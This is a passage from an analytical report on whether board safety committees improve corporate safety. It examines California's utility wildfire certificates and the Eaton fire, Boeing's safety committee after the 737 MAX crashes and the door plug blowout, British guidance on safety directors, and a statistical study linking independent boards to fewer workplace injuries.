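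The reporting requirements are more useful. Every quarter, the utility must list the committee's recommendations and describe what it has done about earlier ones. The draft guidelines also require it to disclose when a meeting produced no recommendations, and to explain why it decided not to carry out a recommendation. Under such a rule, Pike River's directors could have gone 13 months without a safety committee meeting only if someone outside the company had ignored the lapse.

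Recommendations leave out most of what directors do, such as the questions they ask and the proposals they refuse. In December 2019 a campaign group, the Alliance for Nuclear Responsibility, protested that PG&E had left its safety committee's minutes out of a filing. The protest relied on a separate CPUC order rather than the certificate law, according to a ruling on the filing, available on PG&E's website.

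Energy Safety has little room to refuse a certificate. The statute provides that it "shall issue" one, normally within 90 days, to a utility that documents that it has met the conditions. There is no process for revoking a certificate, according to Energy Safety's *Certificate (Formerly Safety Certification) FAQ*.

PG&E received its first certificate in August 2019, a month after the law passed and while still bankrupt. When state officials renewed it in January 2021, they found that PG&E had met the "minimum requirements", according to Utility Dive's *CPUC safety certification eases PG&E access to wildfire insurance fund* (2021).

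### PG&E's record since 2019

State investigators blamed PG&E's equipment for three major fires in the first two years. In October 2019 an idle transmission line started the Kincade fire, which destroyed 374 buildings in Sonoma County. The Zogg fire killed four people in 2020, and the Dixie fire burned nearly a million acres in 2021.

At first the company relied heavily on cutting off power when it expected dangerous winds. One shutoff in October 2019 affected more than 700,000 customer accounts, and another later that month affected more than 900,000. Shutoffs prevent some fires but leave people without lights, refrigeration or medical equipment.

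In 2021 PG&E began adjusting its lines to switch off within a tenth of a second if a branch or another object touches them. It reported that in 2022 ignitions on lines with these settings were about two-thirds below the average for 2018 to 2020. In 2023 the CPUC also approved PG&E's plans to bury 1,230 miles of power lines and put insulated wire on another 778 miles by 2026.

Ignitions are a much better measure than catastrophic fires because enough occur each year to compare one year with another. The fall in 2022 was probably real, and the new settings are a plausible cause. But a wet or calm year also reduces ignitions, and PG&E had an interest in showing that its programme worked.

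It is harder to connect the improvement to the board. PG&E was under pressure from several directions:

- Regulators reviewed its wildfire plans and inspected its lines.
- AB 1054 required the three big utilities to invest $5 billion in safety without earning a return for shareholders, according to the trade association Western Growers.
- The federal judge supervising PG&E's probation added conditions on trimming trees near power lines.
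- The CPUC put the company under a special enforcement process and also used an independent safety monitor.

Any of these could have led PG&E to do the same work with a less experienced board. A safety committee recommendation that led to the fast switch-off settings, or a director's refusal to cut the tree-trimming budget, would be much stronger evidence than the ignition figures. Comparing PG&E with California's other two big utilities would not help much, because the law applied the same board condition to all three at once.

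The safety culture assessments were mixed. In March 2019 NorthStar reported that PG&E still lacked the overall safety strategy it had found missing two years earlier. The CPUC closed its investigation in May 2023, nearly eight years after opening it, but planned to keep tracking 13 of the consultants' recommendations, according to PG&E. Regulators dropped others for reasons that included PG&E having already carried them out or their effect on safety being unclear.

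In January 2025, the CPUC's *Decision Adopting a Safety Culture Assessment Framework for the Large Investor-Owned Utilities* (2025) established regular assessments for all the large utilities. These may eventually show whether safety culture is improving. But for the certificate, a utility only has to agree to implement an assessment's recommendations, even if the results are poor.

### The Eaton fire

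Southern California Edison (SCE), a subsidiary of Edison International, received a new certificate in December 2024. Less than a month later, on 7 January 2025, a fire started beneath one of its transmission towers in Eaton Canyon, near Pasadena. It killed 19 people and destroyed or damaged more than 9,000 homes and businesses, many of them in Altadena.

In August 2026 the Los Angeles County Fire Department concluded that electrical arcing on a tower Southern California Edison no longer used had caused the 2025 Eaton Fire. Two arcs in quick succession dropped burning material onto the ground, and the dry brush caught fire within 12 seconds, according to ABC News' *Southern California Edison equipment blamed for 2025 Eaton Fire in Los Angeles* (2026).

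Lawyers for the victims think a power surge on a nearby line briefly re-energised the idle one. Pedro Pizarro, Edison International's chief executive, did not endorse that theory in July, but told investors that no viable explanation other than the company's equipment had emerged. After the county's report, he said that nobody may ever know exactly how the fire started (Stone, 2026, *Edison CEO says we may never know exactly how Eaton Fire sparked*).

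SCE had last used the line in 1971 and kept it because executives expected to need it again. The danger was known, since an idle line had also started the Kincade fire five years before (Petersen, 2026, *Wildfire victims decry state law protecting utilities from cost of disasters*). A director with relevant safety experience ought to follow major accidents at similar companies. After Kincade, SCE's safety committee would have done well to ask how many idle lines the company had and whether any could become live again.

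*I Wrote the Law That Was Supposed to Protect Altadena* (Holden, 2026) cites company records showing that towers near where the fire began had 94 open work orders at the end of December, nearly three dozen of which involved a risk of ignition. An overdue repair on a neighbouring tower did not necessarily contribute to the fire, but a board safety committee should know about this sort of backlog.

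Petersen also reports that four of Edison International's five top executives received higher bonuses for the year before the fire, even though the number of fires started by SCE's equipment rose sharply. The certificate requires a pay structure that promotes safety, and SCE had a state-approved one. Like the empty rows in BP's safety report for the Gulf of Mexico, the backlog and the bonuses would be worrying even without the fire.

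By the autumn of 2026, about 38,000 plaintiffs had brought some 2,000 lawsuits against SCE and its parent (DiGangi, 2026, *Lack of wildfire reform is having ‘dire and escalating impacts’*). The first trial, due in late January 2027, will deal with inverse condemnation. SCE argues that the doctrine should not apply because the line had been idle so long that it no longer counted as public infrastructure. In October, Judge Laura Seigle refused to rule for SCE without a trial and noted that it had cited no legal authority for that argument, according to Claims Journal's *Edison Must Face Jury Over Equipment's Role in Massive 2025 Fire* (2026). She had earlier refused a similar request from insurers on the other side.

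The CPUC, not the trial court, will decide whether SCE acted reasonably. The company expects to pay little or none of the damage, which some estimates put as high as $45 billion, and says it would owe at most $4 billion if the commission found against it. That cap would not apply if SCE had wilfully disregarded safety, and the company has faced allegations of wilful misconduct.

SCE decided in October 2025 to draw on the state wildfire fund, to which lawmakers had already added $18 billion (von Kaenel, 2025, *Southern California Edison to tap state wildfire fund for Eaton Fire costs*). Energy Safety has since issued the company another certificate.

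### Whether the condition became a formality

Chris Holden, who wrote AB 1054 as a state legislator, is now chief executive of LA Fire Justice. He accuses the CPUC of rubber-stamping safety certificates "that meant nothing", and wants a more rigorous process and mandatory financial consequences for executives after a deadly fire.

The law deserves some of the blame that Holden places on the regulators. He describes the certificates fairly, but he calls the law sound, even though it tells the agency to issue a certificate whenever a utility submits the right documents. Lawmakers should expect an agency with that instruction to just check documents. They amended the section in September 2025 but kept both the board condition and the instruction to issue. The state now calls the document a "certificate", which is more accurate than the earlier "safety certification".

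Joy Chen, who leads the Eaton Fire Survivors Network, argues that protecting shareholders and executives from the cost of fires gives them less reason to prevent fires. Pizarro disagrees, saying that a $4 billion penalty would be very painful and that bankrupt utilities would mean higher bills. Both arguments are mainly about the fund and the cap, but they also affect how to value the safety committee, because the committee is part of what the public receives in return for protecting shareholders and executives.

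Energy Safety replies that a certificate confirms only that a utility has completed certain steps. It does not mean that the utility has done everything possible to prevent fires, and it does not protect the utility from liability. The agency relies on field inspections, audits and reviews of wildfire plans to make utilities safer.

This argument defends the agency reasonably well but offers weak support for the board condition. If inspections and audits are the main checks on safety, a committee of experienced directors adds little that the state can measure. Yet the certificate, which the utility obtains partly by submitting its directors' CVs, still gives the utility a presumption that it acted reasonably.

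The size of the reward may also make strict enforcement less likely. After a fire like Eaton, a utility without a certificate could owe tens of billions of dollars and go bankrupt, which is what the law was meant to prevent. An official who doubted that one director's experience was relevant would have to be very sure before exposing a utility to that risk. A smaller penalty, such as a lower cap for utilities with stronger boards, would be easier to apply.

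## Boeing's safety committee after the 737 MAX crashes

PG&E, Massey and Pike River all had board safety committees before their worst disasters, but Boeing had none when two of its new 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other. It created one in August 2019. Shareholders have sued Boeing's directors twice, over the crashes and over a later accident, and both lawsuits made board papers public. These papers make it possible to compare Boeing's board before and after it had a safety committee.

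Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. In each, a faulty sensor reading triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. The U.S. Department of Justice found that Boeing employees had deceived the U.S. aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), about MCAS.

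### The board before and between the crashes

In a September 2021 opinion, Morgan Zurn, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, wrote that no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety. By her account, the audit committee handled mostly financial risk, and safety was not a regular item at board meetings. Managers had no set procedure for reporting safety matters to the directors. They reported when they chose to, and mostly passed on favourable information. Employees' complaints about safety did not reach the board.

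The directors were also slow to react to the Lion Air crash. They held their first call about it 25 days later, and attendance was optional. They accepted assurances from Dennis Muilenburg, the chairman and chief executive, that the aircraft was safe. In February 2019, the month before the Ethiopian Airlines crash, they put off an internal investigation until regulators finished theirs or the board decided one was appropriate.

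During those five months, a safety committee could have asked whether the aircraft should keep flying until Boeing's engineers finished the MCAS fix they were already working on. The committee could not have rewritten MCAS itself in that time.

Zurn ruled at an early stage of the case, when a judge generally accepts the shareholders' allegations unless the documents contradict them. The directors pointed out in their *Director Defendants’ Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that she had only a "partial record". A fuller record might have made their intentions look better, but it could hardly have shown that the board had a safety committee.

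### What the oversight duty requires

The duty comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the illegal payments. The judge, William Allen, approved a modest settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has an adequate reporting system. He also wrote that suits like this one are perhaps the hardest in corporate law for shareholders to win.

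Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the test in 2006. Directors can breach the duty by making no effort to set up a reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring the information it provides. For years, shareholders who made either argument rarely got past the first stage of a lawsuit.

That began to change with *Marchand v. Barnhill* in June 2019. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream company, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and did not require managers to report on it. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers had briefed the board on operations in general. The Delaware Supreme Court thought this was not enough. Food safety was essential to a company that sold only ice cream, so the directors themselves had to make an effort to monitor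 it.

Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, since safety matters at least as much to an aircraft maker. She allowed the shareholders to argue that the board had no system for overseeing safety and that it had ignored the warning of the first crash. She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, according to *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, a summary of the opinion by the law firm Potter Anderson.

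Directors can meet this duty even if the reporting system is poor, however. Zurn explained in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026), her opinion in the second case, that even gross negligence is not a breach. If a board gave its safety committee two inexperienced members and one thin report a year, its directors would probably not be liable if they read the report and honestly thought the arrangement was adequate.

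### The Aerospace Safety Committee

Boeing's board set up a temporary committee in April 2019 to review how the company designed and developed aircraft. In August, two months after the *Marchand* ruling, it approved a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee. The ruling may have influenced the directors, but the two crashes and the worldwide grounding of the aircraft gave them plenty of other reasons to act.

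In its announcement, Boeing (2019) named three members:

- Edmund Giambastiani, the chair, a retired admiral who had spent his career in nuclear submarines;
- Lynn Good, the chief executive of Duke Energy, an electric utility;
- Lawrence Kellner, a former chief executive of Continental Airlines.

All three came from organisations where safety matters a great deal, and Kellner knew the airline business, but none had made a career of designing or building aircraft. They were the first directors assigned to oversee safety, but all had been on the board during the crashes and had not noticed that nobody was overseeing it.

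The board also recommended a new safety department that would report to both senior management and the committee. The department would investigate anonymous safety concerns and undue pressure on staff from managers. The board further recommended that engineers throughout the company report to the chief engineer instead of the heads of their businesses. These changes probably mattered more in daily work than the committee did, as BP's new safety department probably did after Macondo.

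Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2025) requires the committee to have at least three independent directors, with relevant expertise "to the extent possible". The committee can hire outside experts at the company's expense and meet privately with the chief engineer, the chief aerospace safety officer and the heads of quality and manufacturing. At least twice a year, it reviews the FAA's safety orders for Boeing aircraft and the company's system for employee safety reports, called Speak Up. It also advises the directors who set executive pay about executives' safety performance.

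On paper this is a better arrangement than any of the earlier committees had. BP's committee relied mainly on information from executives, and Pike River's saw neither the gas readings nor the consultants' reports. But Boeing's committee can still only review, question and recommend. Its charter does not let it stop a production line or hold back a delivery, though the full board could tell management to do either.

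Prosecutors treated the committee as a sign of reform. When Boeing agreed in January 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, the U.S. Department of Justice listed the new committee first among the company's "remedial measures".

### The 2021 settlement

Boeing's directors settled the shareholders' suit in November 2021, and Zurn approved the settlement the following February. The directors' insurers paid the company $237.5 million. Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State comptroller, whose pension fund had helped lead the case, hoped the reforms would protect "Boeing and the flying public against future tragedy", according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement*.

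Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a summary by lawyers for the shareholders, lists the main terms. Boeing had to:

- add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or overseeing product safety;
- keep at least three directors with knowledge or experience in those fields;
- write the separation of chairman and chief executive into its bylaws;
- have its chief aerospace safety officer and chief compliance officer report to the safety committee;
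- run an ombudsperson programme for five years.

The committee had existed for more than two years before the settlement, though Zurn's 2026 opinion lists it among the reforms in the agreement. The settlement prevented Boeing from quietly dropping the arrangements once public attention had moved on. Massey's directors had also set up a safety committee under a shareholder settlement, so it was reasonable to doubt that another one would change much.

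The requirement for directors is also loose, since someone with "knowledge" of engineering could meet it without having worked on aircraft. Boeing has exceeded this minimum. John Richardson, a director since 2019, used to run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. In December 2025, Boeing appointed Bradley Tilden, a former head of Alaska Airlines' parent company, to the board and its safety committee (Boeing, 2025).

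The settlement, which Ombuds Blog (2021) quotes, created the ombudsperson for Boeing employees who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf, a narrower role than many summaries suggest. The FAA delegates this work because it has too few inspectors to do it all. The employees who do it can face pressure from managers who want to deliver an aircraft on time. The ombudsperson reports to an executive, but meets the safety committee privately at least once a year and can go to it directly if management isn't dealing with a problem. The mechanics who assemble the aircraft had the Speak Up system instead.

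### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, a 737 MAX 9, at about 15,000 feet, shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills the space for an exit that some airlines don't need. The plane landed safely with 177 people on board, eight of whom had minor injuries.

Spirit AeroSystems, which made about 70 per cent of each 737 MAX, had delivered the aircraft's fuselage to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, with defective rivets. To repair them, workers had to remove four bolts and open the door plug. They closed it again without putting the bolts back. Nobody working on the job that day had experience opening and closing door plugs.

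Boeing's rules required a record whenever someone removed a part, so that others would know to check the reinstallation. The workers made no record, and no inspection followed. According to Michigan Public (2025), investigators never found out who closed the plug, and they concluded that even one of the bolts could have prevented the accident.

The missing bolts were a manufacturing failure, whereas the crashes stemmed from MCAS's design and Boeing's lack of honesty with the regulator about it. Boeing's safety committee had looked at manufacturing repeatedly, unlike BP's, which had hardly looked at drilling before the Macondo blowout.

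### What the committee heard

Zurn's 2026 opinion describes the committee's reports in unusual detail. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting and received a report from the commercial aircraft business each time. This differs sharply from 2018 and is good evidence that the board's own behaviour had changed.

The reports contained plenty of bad news:

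- The pandemic had cost the company experienced workers, and it was struggling to hire replacements.
- Spirit kept delivering defective parts. In October 2023 the board authorised a $100 million investment to support the supplier.
- The amount of debris that workers left inside aircraft was above Boeing's own limit.
- In June 2023, managers told the safety committee that rework, the repair of earlier mistakes, had risen by 2.4 per cent since 2022.
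- In December 2023, a month before the blowout, they reported that employees had filed fewer Speak Up reports than the year before. This could have meant that there were fewer problems or that employees had less faith in the system.

Boeing workers stamp a form to certify that they have completed a step correctly, and some had been stamping forms for steps they had not completed correctly. Managers told the safety committee about this in 2022 and described plans to correct it, including new training and simpler instructions. The 2023 compliance report to the audit committee attributed the problem largely to employee confusion. It also said that the rate of improper stamping had stayed "steady" since 2021 and that the efforts to reduce it had not yet produced "meaningful improvement".

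BP's directors had read almost the same phrase in 2004. Boeing's directors had the right kind of indicator, saw it regularly and knew that management's remedy was not working. The board's committees had been following the problem since 2022, and the rate had not moved, although it might have risen without the committee because so many workers were new. This is better evidence of the committee's effect than the blowout is, because it covers work across the company instead of one aircraft.

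The directors seem to have known less about the process that failed at Renton. Since 2019 the FAA had repeatedly taken action against Boeing over its policy on removing parts. The compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 mentioned that the FAA had sent letters of investigation and formal compliance notices, but the shareholders could not show that anyone had told the board what they were about. A director could have asked for a list of the letters by subject. The opinion does not make clear whether anyone did, and it describes managers' presentations in much more detail than directors' questions.

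### What outside reviewers found

In February 2024 a panel of experts reported to the FAA on Boeing's safety culture. Congress had ordered the review in 2020 because of the crashes, so the panel was not investigating the door plug. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, interviewed over 250 people and made 53 recommendations.

The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety. Many employees did not understand the new safety procedures, which were complicated and kept changing, or were unsure which of several channels to use to report a concern. Boeing had reorganised the staff who certify aircraft for the FAA, which made it harder for managers to punish them for raising problems, but the panel thought managers could still do so.

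These findings are relevant to the committee because it received regular reports on the Speak Up system and on pressure on the certification staff. In August 2022 it also saw the results of a survey of those staff. The panel reached its conclusions by talking to employees at several sites, whereas a committee that relies on presentations is likely to learn more about whether a programme exists than about whether employees trust it.

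The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) finished investigating the blowout in June 2025 and blamed Boeing's failure to give factory workers "adequate training, guidance, and oversight". It also faulted the FAA for failing to ensure that Boeing dealt with "repetitive and systemic" problems in how it removed parts (NTSB, *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, 2025). NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy thought the deficiencies should have been evident to both Boeing and the FAA, according to CBS News.

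The NTSB also concluded that Boeing's safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and reducing hazards before they cause harm, was inadequate in the two years before the accident and had not identified risks proactively. This system produced several of the safety committee's regular reports, including the register of the company's main risks. The directors therefore had a great deal of information, but the process that selected it was weak.

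Neither review blamed the committee by name. The NTSB explained the accident in terms of training and records. The presidential commission on the Macondo blowout had similarly concentrated on the rig and said little about BP's directors.

### Who made the changes

The committee met within a day of the blowout. After the Lion Air crash, the directors had taken more than three weeks to hold an optional call. Circumstances must explain part of the difference, because the blowout was plainly the manufacturer's problem, while the cause of the Lion Air crash was at first uncertain. But with a committee responsible for safety, nobody had to decide whether the blowout warranted a meeting.

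The measures that most affected production came from the FAA.

| 2024 | The FAA | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 January | Grounds 171 aircraft and orders inspections | Safety committee meets |
| 10–18 January | Opens a formal investigation | Committee meets twice more and arranges for members to join an inspection at Renton |
| 24–25 January | Halts the planned expansion of 737 MAX production, capping it at 38 aircraft a month | Renton factory stops work temporarily to review quality |
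| March | Finishes an audit that alleges 97 violations, some of them at Spirit, and wants a plan to correct them within 90 days | Chief executive and chairman announce their departures |
| April–May | Receives Boeing's plan | Managers show the committee a first version before sending the plan to the FAA |
| 30 June | | Board approves the purchase of Spirit |

The cap was the biggest change, because Boeing could no longer earn more by rushing to build more aircraft. To the company's credit, management had already postponed production increases several times because of defects and late parts, and in 2022 it moved the target of 38 aircraft a month from the end of that year to the middle of 2023. But in April 2023 managers told the board that the planned rate was "proceeding with manageable risk", and Zurn's account of the meetings includes no request from the safety committee for a slower rate.

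The quality plan is harder to attribute to the committee. The FAA demanded the plan, set the deadline, and would not lift its production cap until it was satisfied. The committee reviewed the first version a month before it was due and may have improved it, but Boeing would have had to write a plan anyway.

Buying Spirit was the board's own decision. It addressed a problem directors had been hearing about for years, and it gave Boeing direct control over the factory that supplied the defective rivets. The purchase closed in December 2025 and partly reversed an earlier board's decision to sell the business in 2005.

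The board also used its power to change Boeing's management, though under heavy pressure. The head of the 737 programme left in February 2024. In March, the heads of several US airlines asked to meet the directors without the chief executive, David Calhoun. Days later, Calhoun announced that he would leave by the end of the year, and the head of the commercial aircraft business left at once. Kellner, an original member of the safety committee who had become the board's chairman, did not stand for re-election. Kelly Ortberg, an engineer who had run the aerospace supplier Rockwell Collins, became chief executive in August.

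Massey's board also parted with its chief executive only after a disaster. Boeing's directors acted faster, in under three months instead of eight, but in both cases outsiders had stopped trusting the company before the board replaced its chief executive.

### The second lawsuit

Pension funds from Ohio and Oklahoma sued 25 current and former Boeing directors and executives over the blowout. The case came back to Zurn, who dismissed it on 13 August 2026.

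In the first case the shareholders complained that the board knew too little about safety. This time they argued that it knew a great deal and failed to act, and they filled 95 pages with extracts from the reports it received. Zurn described most of these as "yellow flags". They concerned general manufacturing problems that managers were already working on, or issues such as debris that had nothing to do with the missing bolts. None showed the directors a violation of the law so obvious that leaving it to management would have been bad faith.

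The shareholders also compared Boeing to Massey, accusing the directors of setting production targets that the company could not meet safely or legally. Zurn rejected the comparison because Massey's chief executive had allegedly deliberately broken safety law, while nobody claimed that Boeing's production targets were themselves illegal.

She worried that if the suit went ahead, directors on other boards would have good reason to ask for fewer papers, since they could be liable for every problem in them. That concern is sensible and probably justifies the result. But the ruling also shows that a legal victory is weak evidence of safety. The same judge let one case against Boeing's directors proceed and dismissed the next. The main difference was that the board had set up a reporting system in between, which could protect the directors even if it didn't make the aircraft safer.

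Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, partners at the law firm that defended the directors, emphasise the deference that Delaware courts give to boards. Investors may have more success arguing that Boeing misled them about safety. A federal court in Virginia has let shareholders pursue such claims, and at least one of those cases was still pending in August 2026.

### Boeing since the blowout

Boeing says it has been improving steadily. When it settled the first lawsuit, it pointed to "significant actions" it had already taken on safety, and said the new governance terms would further advance safety and quality. In 2025, the NTSB credited both Boeing and the FAA with improving their training and processes since the door plug accident, though its board members thought both still needed to get better at identifying manufacturing risks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures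 led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* (2025).

The FAA's decisions suggest cautious progress. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing safety certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, a power it had taken away after the crashes and later quality problems. Boeing and FAA inspectors were to issue the certificates in alternate weeks. In October the agency raised the 737 MAX production cap to 42 a month after its inspectors reviewed the production lines. These decisions are better evidence than Boeing's own statements because the inspectors were in the factory and the NTSB's criticism of the FAA's earlier leniency had embarrassed the agency.

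In the same month that it restored some of Boeing's certification powers, the FAA proposed fining the company $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged hundreds of quality control failures at Renton and at Spirit, and said that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the certification staff to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet the standards, so that the company could deliver it on schedule. The ombudsperson was supposed to help with this kind of pressure. If the allegation is true, the pressure continued after the settlement, though a single case does not show that the programme was useless, and the staff member may never have contacted the ombudsperson.

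Prosecutors also changed their view of Boeing's reforms, concluding in 2024 that the company had broken its 2021 agreement, partly because it had not properly connected its compliance programme to its safety and quality programmes. Boeing agreed to plead guilty. The U.S. Department of Justice's proposed terms would have required Boeing to have an independent monitor, with a public summary of each annual report, and to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. The directors would also have had to meet the crash victims' families.

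A federal judge rejected the plea deal. The agreement that replaced it in May 2025 lets Boeing avoid prosecution for two years on certain conditions, including paying the families another $444.5 million. It requires a compliance consultant instead of the monitor. Both the agreement and the five-year ombudsperson programme are due to end in 2027, after which Boeing will be freer to decide how much outside checking its directors receive.

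## Surveys and statistical studies of boards and safety

In the histories of BP, PG&E and Boeing, the board's influence is hard to separate from that of regulators, courts and new executives. Surveys and statistical studies are more likely to isolate it because they cover hundreds of companies, but most measure ordinary injuries, and very few examine safety committees or directors with safety expertise.

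### Britain's health and safety directors

In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Commission, then responsible for workplace safety regulation, published a leaflet, *Directors' responsibilities for health and safety*, recommending that every board appoint one of its members as "health and safety director". This person would make sure that the board reviewed safety at least once a year, heard about serious failures and considered safety in all its decisions. The commission did not ask for an independent director, and allowed the chairman or chief executive to take the job. It also warned that the role should not detract from the responsibilities of the whole board.

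HSE then surveyed large public and private organisations in 2001, 2003 and 2005. *Health and safety responsibilities of company directors and management board members*, published by HSE, reports that the share of organisations that said their board directed health and safety rose from 58 per cent to 66 per cent and then 79 per cent. According to *HSE reports increase in corporate responsibility for health and safety*, the 2003 survey covered 400 organisations, including companies from the FTSE 350 index of large British firms, other large companies, and public and voluntary bodies.

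That is a big rise in four years, but it is weak evidence of what the leaflet achieved. HSE had no comparison group of organisations that had not seen the leaflet, and the answers were self-reported. Respondents' reasons for involving the board also changed little, and the main one was a greater general concern for health and safety.

Ebbevi, Von Thiele Schwarz and colleagues (2021), in *Boards of directors' influences on occupational health and safety*, give more detail from the 2003 survey. Among companies with more than 250 employees, 82 per cent had a nominated director, 74 per cent of boards used audit reports and 60 per cent discussed health and safety every quarter. By comparison, 66 per cent of organisations had boards that directed safety. The 82 and 66 per cent figures may cover slightly different groups, but they suggest that some companies named a director without seeing safety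 as the board's responsibility.

In June 2004 a minister, Jane Kennedy, told Parliament that research had found the voluntary approach was working and no new law was necessary (Hansard, *Health and safety corporate*). The following year the government asked for an evaluation of all the legal and voluntary measures on directors' responsibility (HSE website).

Most of the directors thought legal duties would be useful, though few suggested them unprompted. Only a small minority volunteered that such duties might deter people from becoming directors. Unlike New Zealand, Britain nevertheless kept to guidance rather than imposing legal duties.

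### From one director to the whole board

In 2006, HSE's *Defining best practice in corporate occupational health and safety governance* reported a lack of engagement among leaders in many sectors, and found that directors were still unclear about their role. In May that year, the commission asked for new guidance that would reach boards better. Naming one director for safety does not help much if the others don't know their own role.

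Britain's Institute of Directors led the writing of the consultation draft in *Directors' Duties on Health and Safety at Work* (2007), with a steering group from business, trade unions, charities, local government and the health service. The draft gave board members "both collective and individual responsibility" for health and safety. Executive directors had to develop policies and respond to new risks, and non-executives had to make sure the company dealt with safety properly. Appointing a health and safety director became optional, though it could send "a strong signal", and a separate board committee might be right in some cases.

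The commission had found that boards needed a clearer account of what all their members should do, not that the named directors were failing. More generally, some of the literature that Ebbevi and colleagues reviewed warns against relying on one safety director, who can become a scapegoat or get into power struggles with directors who have other responsibilities.

The final guidance came out in October 2007. Judith Hackitt, the commission's new chair, said of directors that "it is their action and delivery which will really count", according to HSE.

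About a year later, HSE commissioned a telephone survey of 1,600 randomly chosen directors of organisations with at least five employees. Day reports in *Health, work and director leadership* that 25 per cent had heard of the guidance and about one in eight had read it. Awareness was 54 per cent on the boards of health service organisations and 19 per cent in hotels and catering. Safety was on the board's agenda at 65 per cent of organisations, but only 4 per cent had added it since the guidance came out. Even if the guidance caused all of these additions, its early effect was small.

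A board can also put safety on its agenda without making the workplace safer. HSE seems to have recognised this, because its *Director leadership behaviour research* included interviews at 30 of the organisations with safety managers and shop-floor workers as well as directors. Workers can at least contradict a director who claims to have changed something.

The other British evidence consists of success stories. HSE collected 34 of them in *Case studies that identify and exemplify boards of directors who provide leadership* to persuade business leaders. HSE's revised guidance, *Leading health and safety at work* (2013), kept the emphasis on the whole board and added short cases with numbers. Mid and West Wales Fire and Rescue Service made one of its directors the health and safety director, and reported that its injury rate halved in three years. British Sugar gave safety responsibilities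 to all its directors after three deaths in 2003, and its injury rates fell by two-thirds over ten years.

These two organisations chose opposite arrangements, and both reported large improvements. Both also started audits and worked more closely with their staff, so it is impossible to tell how much either arrangement contributed. A collection of successes leaves out any organisation that did the same things and saw no improvement.

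### Independent boards and injury rates

Lixiong Guo of the University of Mississippi and Zhiyan Wang of Wingate University found a better comparison. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq introduced rules requiring independent directors to make up more than half of each listed company's board. The committees for audit, pay and nominations had to be fully independent. Many companies already met the rule for the board, but the others were forced to change. Guo and Wang compared injuries at the two groups' workplaces before and after the change. They summarise the results in *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

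The study's data run from 1996 to 2008 and cover 377 parent companies. The rules forced 88 of these companies, with nearly 1,600 sites, to move to an independent board. The other companies, with more than 4,100 sites, were the comparison group. The data contain almost 35,000 observations, each covering one site for one year, according to Safety+Health's *Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say*.

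The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other. Suppose these are the average numbers of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers a year:

| Invented figures | Before the rules | After the rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites whose parent had to change its board | 13 | 10.5 | −2.5 |
| Sites whose parent already complied | 9 | 7.5 | −1.5 |
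| Difference between the changes | | | −1.0 |

In a simple before-and-after comparison, the new boards would appear to have prevented 2.5 injuries per 100 workers. But injuries also fell by 1.5 at companies that already had independent boards, perhaps because of better equipment or a shift to less dangerous work. The method subtracts that 1.5, leaving 1.0 as the estimated effect of the new boards. If the two groups are the same size, the average of all four figures is 10, so the effect is 10 per cent of the sample mean.

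Guo and Wang's estimate was 9 per cent of the sample mean. The probability that a site violated OSHA's safety standards also fell, by 17 per cent of its mean. Moving to a fully independent audit committee also had a large positive effect on safety.

They attribute this to the directors' incentives. Independent directors depend more on shareholders' approval for their careers than other directors do, so they have more reason to correct managers who spend too little on safety. Several of the results fit this account. The improvement was larger at companies with more media coverage and a higher risk of employee lawsuits, where a scandal would do more damage to a director's reputation. It was concentrated at companies with above-average ownership by long-term, employee-friendly institutional investors. It was smaller where there was a strong union or tough competition, which the researchers think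 already limit how far managers can neglect safety.

They also found two ways the boards could have brought about the improvement. Companies with newly independent boards spent more on safety relative to their assets and sales, and were more likely to include safety targets in the chief executive's pay contract. BP's records mostly lack this kind of link between the board and the workplace.

None of this required directors who knew anything about safety, because the exchanges' rules concerned only independence. If the result is right, directors without technical knowledge can still improve everyday safety by approving spending on it and setting the chief executive's targets. The result doesn't show that they would recognise the signs of a coming disaster.

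### How far to trust the result

The method assumes that without the new rules, injuries would have fallen by the same amount in both groups, which nobody can check directly. The groups were already quite different in 2000 and 2001, when the companies that later had to change had 28 per cent fewer independent directors and nearly 4.4 more injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers a year.

A gap that large could create a false effect. In the invented example, the rate at the comparison sites fell by a sixth. If the rate at the other sites had also fallen by a sixth, for reasons unrelated to their boards, it would have dropped from 13 to about 10.8. The method would then have shown the new directors preventing about 0.7 injuries per 100 workers, when they had prevented none. The finding is therefore much more convincing if it also holds for percentage changes.

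Sites with the same parent company share a board, so the evidence comes from 88 changes of board, not 1,600. A few large companies that closed dangerous factories after 2003 for unrelated reasons could shift the average.

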